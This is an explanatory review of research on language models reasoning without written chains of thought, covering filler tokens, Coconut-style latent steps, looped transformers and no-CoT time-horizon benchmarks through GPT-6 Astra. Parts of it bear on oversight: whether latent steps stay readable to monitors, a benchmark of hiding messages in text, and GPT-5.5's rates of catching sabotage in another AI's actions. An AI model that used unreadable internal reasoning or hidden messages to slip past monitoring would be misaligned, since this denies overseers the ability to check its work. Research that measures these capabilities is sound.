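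Performance improved with size only up to a point. Beyond it, larger networks could match the best result but didn't improve on it, and with prolonged training they overfitted and got worse. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient size depends on how complicated the collection of facts is. They measure this with "graph search entropy":

H(G) = N × (log λ + H_r)

Here N is the number of entities. Imagine wandering from entity to entity along the facts that link them, as unpredictably as possible. Then log λ is the average uncertainty about which entity comes next, and H_r is the uncertainty about which relation leads there. (λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked.)

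Each additional bit of this entropy required about 124 more parameters, so a network could reason over at most about 0.008 bits per parameter. Earlier work had found that networks can memorise about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Wang and colleagues think the figures differ partly because reasoning is harder than memorising and partly because information was measured differently. Their formula, fitted to artificial data, also came close to predicting the best network size for a real collection of 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities.

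Enlarging a network without giving it richer data may therefore not improve this kind of reasoning. Frontier models haven't necessarily reached such a limit, because their training data are vastly more complicated. The pattern was clearest when Wang and colleagues replaced all names with random numbers. It was noisier with ordinary sentences, where meaningful names might reduce the number of parameters a network needs.

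### Pauses and filler

In theory, filler tokens add width but not depth to a network's computation, and the network still has to learn to use them. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) created a pause token and inserted it at random places in the pretraining text of a one-billion-parameter model. During fine-tuning, they put 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer and ignored the model's predictions until the last pause.

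The model trained with pauses beat one trained without them on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points, on a test of finding answers in a passage. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and rarer, and GSM8K accuracy fell. The larger gains apparently depended on including pauses in pretraining too.

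Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found that small transformers could learn to use rows of filler dots on problems that split into many parallel parts, but learning this was difficult and required a particular mixture of training examples. When they mixed the dots with written chains that adapted to each problem, the dots gave no benefit on the longer inputs. In one successful run on shorter inputs, the network still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them. Filler now helps some released models without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that it raised the open model Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on sums of two recalled numbers.

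### Removing the written steps gradually

Pause tokens give a network more computation but no help in deciding what to compute. Written steps can provide that help during training, even if the finished model doesn't write them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model that wrote out its steps, then gradually removed them during training.

Deng and colleagues first trained a model to write out its working for multiplication problems. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. They wrote numbers backwards because that makes the digits easier to predict, so the model learned to write "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then "8 0 4". They then deleted the first token of the working from the training examples and continued training, then deleted the next, until only the question and answer remained. At each stage the network had to do a little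 more of the calculation internally, with the rest of the working still there to guide it.

Deleting tokens made training unstable. To stabilize it, Deng and colleagues reset the training algorithm's running statistics after each deletion, and occasionally deleted more tokens than scheduled so that the next stage would be less disruptive. For the longer multiplication problems, they removed eight tokens in each pass through the data, which worked better than removing 16.

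With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out the steps, which had taken about 246 tokens in full. The same model trained directly on questions and answers got 29% of four-digit products right and 1% of five-digit products. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so a shallow network can do it in theory, but ordinary training didn't teach the model how.

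On the five-digit problems, accuracy among another project's models, all trained to answer directly, rose from 56% with 100 million parameters to 90% with two billion. Gradually removing the written steps during training raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 1% to 95% without making the model larger. The comparison is rough because the two projects trained their models differently, but size helped, and the better training schedule helped at least as much in a far smaller network.

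The results on GSM8K were less impressive:

| Model | Trained without steps | Steps gradually removed | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

GPT-2 Small recovered about 60% of the benefit of written reasoning, Mistral 7B about 43%, and Phi-3 only about 7%. The models differ in more than size, so these results don't isolate its effect, but they show no sign that the method works better in larger models. GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do 11-digit multiplication without any written steps. With some of the steps removed, it was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as when it wrote them all.

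Gwern expects new generations of models to do at once what earlier ones worked out in writing. Deng and colleagues' method is a small-scale version of this.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained the same network both to answer immediately and to write out a proof. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and if–then rules. They prevented the network from using either kind of answer to produce the other. They also used pairs of almost identical problems with opposite answers, so that the network couldn't rely on superficial clues such as the number of rules.

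In the eight-layer networks, learning to write proofs raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 19 points on problems like those in training, and by 15 points on problems with up to twice as many statements. The gain was less than one point on problems that were both larger and needed longer proofs than any in training. Deeper networks answering directly came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on the larger problems, but problems that needed longer proofs still required written reasoning. Depth clearly mattered here, though in combination with training data designed to block shortcuts.

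### Coconut: feeding activations back in

A developer can also change the network so that it takes intermediate steps without turning them into words. The best-known design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built on GPT-2. It works as follows:

1. The network reads the question and a marker that switches it into latent mode.
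2. The last layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state. An ordinary model would use it to choose a word, and the numbers representing that word would then go into the bottom layer at the next position. Coconut puts the hidden state itself there.
3. All the layers run again. They can use everything at earlier positions, and they produce a new hidden state, which goes back in at the bottom in the same way.
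4. After a fixed number of rounds, another marker switches the network back to text, and it writes the answer.

Each round is a full pass through the network, so it adds serial depth, just as writing a token does. But a hidden state can carry hundreds of numbers, while a written token records only which word the model chose.

Hao and colleagues began training with ordinary written solutions, then replaced the first written step with latent steps, then the first two, and so on. In maths, they used two latent steps for each written one, and six in total. The training score covered only the remaining text, so the latent steps had no set content and were trained only to help predict that text. Since each latent step needs the result of the one before, they must be computed in sequence during training, which loses much of the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train.

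On GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 16.5% when trained to answer directly, 42.9% with a written chain of thought and 34.1% with Coconut. Coconut achieved about two-thirds of the gain from writing out the reasoning. It generated about 8 tokens per problem, compared with 25 for the written chain.

Hao and colleagues also tested what produced the gain. A model given the same gradual training but no latent steps scored 21.6%. Putting pause tokens where the latent steps would go raised this to 24.1%, and feeding back hidden states instead, as Coconut does, raised it to 34.1%. So of the 17.6 points Coconut gained over direct answers, about 5 came from the training schedule, 2.5 from the extra positions and 10 from feeding back hidden states. Without the gradual schedule, Coconut scored only 14.4%, below the model with no latent steps.

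Later methods give the latent steps more guidance. CODI, by Shen and colleagues, trains a network with latent steps alongside one that writes, and makes their hidden states match at a key token. *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises every latent step, which makes training more stable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, compared Coconut and CODI on two base models and got these GSM8K results:

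| Base model and method | No steps | Latent steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Coconut | 16.8% | 33.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, CODI | 16.8% | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 30.1% | 35.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 30.1% | 56.0% | 59.4% |

On GPT-2, the Coconut result held up and CODI matched written reasoning. On the larger Llama model, Coconut recovered only about a fifth of the benefit of writing, while CODI recovered nearly nine-tenths. Shen and colleagues had reported 45.3% for Coconut on the same Llama model, so the result depends on details of training. Latent steps can therefore provide most of the benefit of short written chains in models this small, provided that written chains guide the training.

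### Looped transformers: running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it predicts the next token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes how the network converts a token into numbers once, passes them through the block, and sends the output back through the same block. A block of four layers repeated six times does as much serial work as a 24-layer network, with the parameters of only four layers.

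In their version, the network keeps a separate memory for each repetition. On the third repetition at one token, it can read only what it computed on the third repetition at earlier tokens. An ordinary transformer has the same restriction, since each layer reads only that layer's results from earlier positions. Coconut instead sends the finished result of a whole pass to a new position, so every latent step lengthens the sequence, while a looped network's extra repetitions do not.

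Looping might also fix the gap in Wang and colleagues' grokking experiment. Their eight-layer network needed a second copy of a fact in its upper layers to use it for the second hop. A looped network uses the same parameters on every pass, so it could look up Michelle on one pass and her birth year on the next from a single store of facts. Wang and colleagues suggested recurrence as a remedy.

Zhou and Lu prove that a looped network that repeats its block L times can put L steps of a written computation into each token, which shortens the chain by a factor of L. They ran no experiments, and their proof assumes that the network's memory already contains the right starting values. They also point out that if the network writes only every tenth step, ordinary next-token prediction gives it no direct feedback on the nine steps in between. Coconut had the same training problem, and its results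 collapsed without the gradual schedule.

Researchers have pretrained language models of this general type, including Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) describes models that repeat their computation, some built from Mamba2, an alternative to the transformer. The Mamba2-based models beat the original Mamba2 on three tests of common sense and elementary science, although the original had trained on 1.5 times as much data. Their perplexity also stayed steady on longer texts, while the original's rose. These results show that repetition can improve a language model, but they don't compare it with written reasoning on the same problems.

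### What the latent steps contain

Supporters of latent reasoning often argue that a hidden state can hold several possible next steps at once, while a written chain can follow only one. Hao and colleagues reported evidence of this on ProsQA, a logic puzzle they designed, in which the network must find a route through statements such as "every dax is a wug". Coconut scored 97.0% on it, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning.

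Hao and colleagues interrupted the latent steps and checked which concept the network would name next. In one puzzle, the most probable concept after one latent step was "lempus", at 0.33. After two steps it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which branches from a different concept. The network had apparently kept other options available after the first step, and they compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

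But their own results already gave a reason for doubt. On the same puzzles, the version with no latent steps scored 95.5%, and the version with pause tokens scored 96.6%. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Illusion of Superposition?* and then removed the latent steps from the trained Coconut model. Accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 96.6%. The final answer was already the model's leading candidate before the first latent step and remained so throughout. A model that wrote out its reasoning first favoured each correct intermediate concept and reached the answer only at the end.

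Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same with Coconut and CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers cut off their latent reasoning before it began. Models that wrote their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it to reach their usual answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained single models that could answer directly, with latent steps or in writing, so all three modes had the same training. Latent steps lost almost all their advantage over direct answers on the logic puzzles. Most of Coconut's success on ProsQA therefore seems to come from its training. The model may still search in parallel while it reads the question, but that wouldn't involve the latent steps.

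Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did find signs that small networks represented several candidates at once when trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzle. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with latent steps and 13.8% without them. Deeper networks relied on the steps less. An eight-layer network scored 80.7% with them and 62.8% without, and a twelve-layer network scored 61.6% with them and 63.0% without. The deeper networks had learned a shortcut that sometimes worked in a single pass, and it stopped them from learning the better method.

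Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested a technique called Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, a released reasoning model. The model receives a probability-weighted average of all possible tokens instead of one chosen token. These mixtures were usually close to a single token, with about as much uncertainty as a 96-to-4 split between two tokens. Within the first few layers, the model processed them almost exactly as it would have processed the most likely token alone. The researchers think that training on ordinary text teaches models to settle on one token in their last layers, which makes it hard to keep alternatives open.

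The latent steps do matter on GSM8K, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them there. They used the part of the network that normally chooses the next token to convert each latent step into a list of the ten words or numbers it most resembled. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. The lists contained 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two intermediate results and the answer in the right order.

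A program searched for complete solutions of this kind. When the model answered correctly, the program found the expected solution up to 65–93% of the time, depending on the model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a way to recover the reasoning without knowing the solution in advance. They guessed a step from the lists, changed the numbers in the question and checked whether the lists changed accordingly. This method gave a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

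These latent steps mostly look like compressed versions of the written steps they replaced. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to monitor such models, but the resemblance may come from the training, since both methods start from human-readable solutions of at most eight steps. If a developer trained latent steps only on whether the final answer was right, the training would do less to make them resemble written arithmetic.

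### Why frontier models may differ

A small network trained on one task can use all its parameters for that task. Deng and colleagues' 117-million-parameter network multiplied nine-digit numbers, while GPT-4 got only 4% of four-digit products right without written steps. This doesn't show that the small network was the better reasoner, because a general model has to fit thousands of skills into the same layers and select the one each question requires.

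The reasoning in these experiments is also short. Coconut replaced written chains averaging 25 tokens, and its logic puzzles took at most six steps, while current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, including false starts and checks. Even work that extends these methods to larger networks stays far below frontier scale. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies how latent steps affect one another, uses models with up to four billion parameters.

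But small experiments can also make unwritten reasoning look harder than it is. Two-hop reasoning was only beginning to appear in Allen-Zhu's largest networks, and he expects larger ones may well learn it. An experiment that stopped at three billion parameters would have shown no sign of it. Developers may also include multi-step questions in their pretraining data, or train on cleaned-up reasoning from earlier models, which could teach the same skills that researchers had to teach deliberately in these experiments. When a frontier model answers a two-hop question immediately, outsiders usually can't tell whether its size or its training data explains the ability.

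## Tests of released models with written reasoning switched off

Outsiders can make a finished frontier model answer a hard question immediately and check the answer, even though they can't control how the company trains it. These no-CoT tests measure within-network reasoning in the models people use. Researchers can also give old and new models the same questions to see how quickly this ability is improving.

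### Making a model answer at once

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. He first showed them ten solved problems in the same format and told them to reply immediately with just the number. With Anthropic's models, he also wrote the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so that the model's next token had to begin the number.

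Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% on a set of math problems, compared with 91% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4 scored 17% without written reasoning. The problems include counting the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs and counting the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. In one version of the test, Opus 4.5 got the octopus problem right and the palindrome problem wrong.

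Greenblatt had to assemble the set himself because models had apparently memorised the usual problem sets. Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without reasoning on the MATH benchmark and on past problems from two American contests, the AMC and AIME, and it did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model working out the answers should have done worse on the hard ones. The new set comes mostly from a US middle-school competition and little-known Hungarian contests, and success on it fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Most of these problems are probably in the training data too, but usually without the answer beside them.

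A model can still reason in text in "thinking off" mode, as Ho and Berg found with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gemini 3 Pro has no such mode. To test it later, Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote the start of each reply, limited replies to 20 tokens and counted any response returned with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that undetected reasoning greatly inflated the model's scores at a bit less than 10%. The model did no better than chance on the hardest questions, where such reasoning should have helped most.

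Long answers create a similar problem, because a model that has to write a program, for example, can reason in the comments or in lines of code that do nothing. The cleanest tests therefore use questions with very short answers.

The short-answer format can also make a model look worse than it is, since reasoning models have learned to write at length before answering. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that Qwen3.5-397B got about 90% of four-digit multiplications right without written reasoning. When they put a list of animals or fruits between the question and the answer, its score fell to nearly zero. The model had started producing long outputs instead of short answers, so the low score is weak evidence about its ability to multiply.

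Solved examples also matter. On sums of two recalled facts, Opus 4.5 scored 65% with no examples and the question stated once, and 85% when Greenblatt stated the question five times. A low score in a no-CoT test is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, provided the tester has ruled out memorisation and hidden steps.

### Turning scores into minutes

A score of 45% depends on how hard the questions happen to be. To compare models on a more meaningful scale, researchers estimate the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for the questions that a model gets right half the time. They assume that a model's success rate, p, falls with the time a person needs, t, along a logistic curve:

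p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. In this equation, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall linearly with the logarithm of t.

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions that take people 30 seconds and 20% of those that take 8 minutes. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The logarithms of these odds are equally far above and below zero, so the line reaches even odds halfway between the two times on a logarithmic scale. Eight minutes is four doublings of 30 seconds, so the horizon is two doublings, or 2 minutes, and b is 1. The fitted curve predicts 67% success on one-minute questions and 33% on four-minute questions.

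With real data, a computer finds the h and b that make the observed right and wrong answers across thousands of questions most likely. A given improvement lengthens the horizon more when the curve is flatter, meaning b is smaller. If training doubles the model's odds of answering each question correctly, its horizon goes from 2 minutes to 4 when b is 1, but from 2 minutes to 8 when b is 0.5. Flat curves are common in practice. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports values of b between 0.26 and 0.55 for that model. On such a curve, a few percentage points of accuracy can move the horizon by minutes.

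### The trend from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5

In 2026 a group from Redwood Research and several partner programmes applied this method to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors including Greenblatt, extends Greenblatt's earlier work. It describes a suite of 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text.

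They estimate that GPT-5.5 has a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and that the horizon of frontier models has doubled every 373 days. At that rate, a three-minute horizon in 2026 corresponds to a second or two in 2019. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days, so the horizon could be growing by a factor of 1.4 to 4.6 a year.

Ward and colleagues got this interval by repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and model answers from their data, with some items repeated and others missing, and varied the human times to reflect the uncertainty in those times. The central estimate changed little when they dropped any one model or added tasks with longer answers.

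The horizon of any single model is much less certain. For GPT-5.5, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the study's interval as 0.84 to 62 minutes. One reason is that the main, short-answer part of the suite has very few questions that take people a long time. The only tasks that take people more than half an hour involve spotting sabotage in a record of another AI's actions. At a threshold that allows few false alarms, GPT-5.5 caught 56% of the sabotage from the actions alone and 99% when it could also read the other AI's reasoning.

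These scores keep the right-hand end of the curve high, but they may have little to do with long reasoning. A person needs a long time partly because reading the record is slow, whereas a transformer processes the whole record in parallel. If the model can recognise sabotage from a few telltale lines, it can do a task that takes a person an hour without a long chain of dependent steps.

### What the minutes mean

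Ward and colleagues used measured human times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed another model, Claude Opus 4.7, examples of real human times and asked it to estimate how long a person would take. The human times for Greenblatt's maths problems are all model estimates. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a student good enough to qualify for the AIME, and it correctly answered about half of the problems it had rated at three to four minutes.

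If all the estimates were twice the true times, every model's horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error depended on difficulty, for example if Claude overestimated the times for hard questions by a larger factor than those for easy ones. Using only questions with measured human times gives a doubling time of 349 days, close to the main estimate, but the interval runs from 166 to 1,883 days. The measured times therefore don't contradict the trend, but on their own they can hardly distinguish rapid growth from slow growth.

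Horizons for models that are allowed to reason in writing have the same weakness. METR (2026), the research organisation that popularised the method, had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. It also found that its trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

Ward and colleagues checked their results with a second measure, which doesn't depend on how long people take. They had o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can answer half of the questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens. That token count has doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days.

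The two measures agree fairly well, which makes it less likely that the trend comes from bad time estimates. The interval for tokens is narrower partly because the researchers didn't model any uncertainty in the token counts. The figure of 1,500 tokens isn't a count of the steps that GPT-5.5 takes internally, because even o3-mini's shortest successful attempt may include restatements and checks, and a larger network may know a result that o3-mini has to derive.

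The human times assume that people have paper, a pencil and a calculator. The model can't write anything down, so a three-minute horizon is more impressive than it sounds. But the calculator shortens the human time for tasks that are easy for models. GPT-5.5 got every problem in the suite's arithmetic benchmark right. Multiplying two four-digit numbers might take a person several minutes in their head but only seconds on a calculator, and the horizon is calculated from the calculator time.

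A single horizon also averages over uneven skills. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored 84% on grade-school word problems, 64% on graduate-level science questions, 39% on competition maths, 34% on chess puzzles and 25% on sudoku. It scored 3% on KenKen, a number puzzle related to sudoku, and 1% on ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring the rule behind a set of coloured grids. A three-minute horizon is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do on any particular three-minute task. Progress was more even across domains, with horizons doubling every 246 to 387 days.

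Some of these questions test knowledge as much as reasoning. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their suite includes factual recall and that the headline number tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly". Recall can help even with a new maths problem. The octopus question asks how many ways there are to pair up eight things, and a model that has seen a lot of combinatorics may already know that the number is 105. A person who had to work that out might need three minutes, while someone who remembered it would only need to recognise that the question is about pairings. The time a person needs therefore doesn't show whether the network worked out the answer or recalled it.

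### Repeated questions and filler

Before 2024, adding meaningless tokens before the answer did not help released models. Greenblatt tested newer models by either stating a maths problem five times or following it with the numbers from 1 to 300. Many of these models benefited, without being specially trained to use the extra tokens.

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated five times | Counting to 300 |
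|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

A commenter suggested that the longer prompt might just be a signal to try harder. Greenblatt then told Opus 4.5 that it would get filler but left the filler out, and it scored 45.8%, about its usual score. When he supplied the filler but called it a distraction, the model scored 51.1%. So the tokens themselves make the difference, however the prompt describes them. Three hundred words of lorem ipsum, a nonsense Latin dummy text, worked as well as counting.

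The gain of six percentage points is modest. Greenblatt estimates that repeats lengthen the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3 for models able to use them. The effect is larger on pure arithmetic, where ten repeats raised Opus 4.5's score from 46% to 60%. He can't rule out that repeats help only with the arithmetic in the maths problems.

Some open models gain much more from filler on other tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Adding filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. The filler helped only when it came after the question. We would expect this if the network works on the question at the filler positions, since each token can draw only on earlier ones.

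They then ran the model on pairs of sums like Mozart's age at death plus 93, with different facts in each sum, and copied the activations at the filler positions from one run into the other. In 13% of cases the model then gave the other sum's answer, so these positions carry information that the answer depends on. When the model got a sum of two facts wrong, they could usually find both facts in its activations but not the total, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

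On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the filler in the same layer order as without filler, with early values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. The network seemed to be spreading its usual single pass over more positions, which fits the theory that filler adds width but no depth.

Extra computation doesn't explain every gain, though. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 frontier models with up to 17 kinds of filler and found improvements of up to 13 points, but the best kind depended on the model, the task and the number of solved examples. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most with no examples gave the best results with ten. In one experiment, the researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving information from anything before them, including the question, and multiplication still improved. The network can't have used those positions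 to work on the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the network distributes its attention.

The evidence on model size looks contradictory. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Gains from filler reached 12.4 points, and smaller models tended to benefit more than larger ones. Greenblatt found the opposite on maths, where the weakest models gained nothing. The results may differ because filler can help either by adding useful computation or by changing a model's behaviour in some simpler way, and the two kinds of gain need not both grow with capability.

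### Two and three hops on real facts

Maths problems often have more than one route to the answer, so it is unclear how many dependent steps the network has taken. Questions with several hops give more control over the number of steps, but it is hard to write ones that a model can't answer by association. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might say the United States just because she is American. Balesni and colleagues avoided such shortcuts by using invented facts, but models were unusually bad at combining them.

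Greenblatt went back to real facts and combined them in ways unlikely to appear in any text. A typical two-hop question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. A three-hop question might ask for the state flower of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. He chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

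| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Not knowing the facts isn't the main problem, since Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 97% of the full questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, but did worse than Opus 4 when it couldn't. Familiarity with the facts does seem to matter. On a set limited to better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly.

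Models are much better at recalling several independent facts than at recalling facts that each depend on the one before. When asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7% and 36%. Opus 4.5 almost never makes a mistake when asked only to name the element with a given atomic number.

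The sums are also good evidence against memorisation. When adding six recalled numbers, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total about three-quarters of the time, although the typical total was nearly 300. Hardly anyone can have published the sums of such unrelated numbers, so the network must have been calculating them, at least approximately.

Dependent steps are easier when the model doesn't have to recall anything. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible answers for each hop and repeated the question and tables. The model then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of four-hop questions. The bottleneck on the original questions therefore seems to be retrieving a fact in the later layers after finding the bridge in the earlier ones, as it was for Wang and colleagues' small network.

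In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought by 2026. His test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder question of his added a step from a sum to an element. Gemini 3 Pro answered that one correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never did.

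### Whether scale explains the trend

Successive models have clearly become better at answering without written steps, but they differ in much more than size. Companies have changed their training data, added reinforcement learning and mostly stopped publishing parameter counts. Scale could therefore explain nearly all of Ward and colleagues' trend or rather little of it.

When Greenblatt's maths problems were stated only once, OpenAI's models hardly improved for over two and a half years. GPT-4 scored 16.6%, GPT-4o 19.2%, GPT-4.1 20.2% and GPT-5.1 20.9%. OpenAI introduced reasoning models during that time, so reinforcement learning on long written chains of reasoning doesn't seem to have done much for its models' immediate answers. Anthropic's models rose from 19% with Opus 3 (22% with repeats) to 45% with Opus 4.5 in under two years.

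OpenAI's flat scores fit Mowshowitz's view that the company's pretraining barely improved until after GPT-5.2, as does GPT-5.5's 39% on competition maths in the later study. But GPT-5.2 had already reached 27%, and it scored 25% on pure arithmetic, up from GPT-5.1's 16%. Something else, such as a different mix of training data, must have helped before the later pretraining gains.

Size probably matters more for combining recalled facts than for maths. Allen-Zhu, whose largest networks barely managed two hops, expects three hops to need even larger training runs. Among released models, Opus 4 beats the newer Opus 4.5 at two-hop questions but scores 37% in maths to Opus 4.5's 45%. Opus 4.5 costs a third as much to use, and Greenblatt suggests that it may be a smaller model. If so, better training more than made up for the smaller size in maths, but not in combining facts.

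The open models Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 have about the same number of parameters, but K2.5 has had more training, including training to reason in writing. With that reasoning suppressed and no filler, K2.5 scored 39% on sums of two recalled facts in tests by Brauer and colleagues, against 27% for K2, and 31% on systems of equations, against 18%. The test conditions weren't identical, but the gap is hard to attribute to a larger network.

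## GPT-6 Astra: a large jump in unwritten reasoning and its possible causes

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Over the previous seven years, the no-CoT horizon of the best models had doubled roughly once a year, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5. Astra did so much better on the same tests that the method could not reliably estimate its horizon. Astra is still a reasoning model, as Raschka points out, and normally writes a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI has published too little about how it built Astra for outsiders to be sure why it can do far more without writing one than earlier models could.

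### Scores on the existing tests

Researchers ran Astra on 37 of the 43 benchmarks in Ward and colleagues' suite and told it to answer immediately. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, with a median gain of 12 percentage points.

| Test, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (an easier version of ARC-AGI-2) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
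| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The gains were very uneven. Astra's score rose from almost zero to more than 50% on ARC-AGI-2, but by only 6 points on sudoku. It made no mistakes on n-hop lookup, where each answer determines the next lookup, even on chains of ten. Astra still fails most sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which often require the solver to try a number, follow the consequences and start again if they lead to a contradiction.

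Putting filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 500) after each problem further raised Astra's maths accuracy by about 12 points, to nearly 90%. Claude Opus 4.5 had needed written reasoning to score about as well on almost the same problems. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the roughly 71,000 samples. On a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, however, adding just ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

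### Why the horizon is ill-defined

Ward and colleagues' method works well only if the model fails many of the questions that take people longest. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four, and the suite has few long questions. The fitted curve therefore falls very gradually and crosses 50% in a region with hardly any data.

For the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the fit gives a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours. Resampling the data gave a median of 7.2 hours and a 95% interval from 13 minutes to far beyond what the suite could measure.

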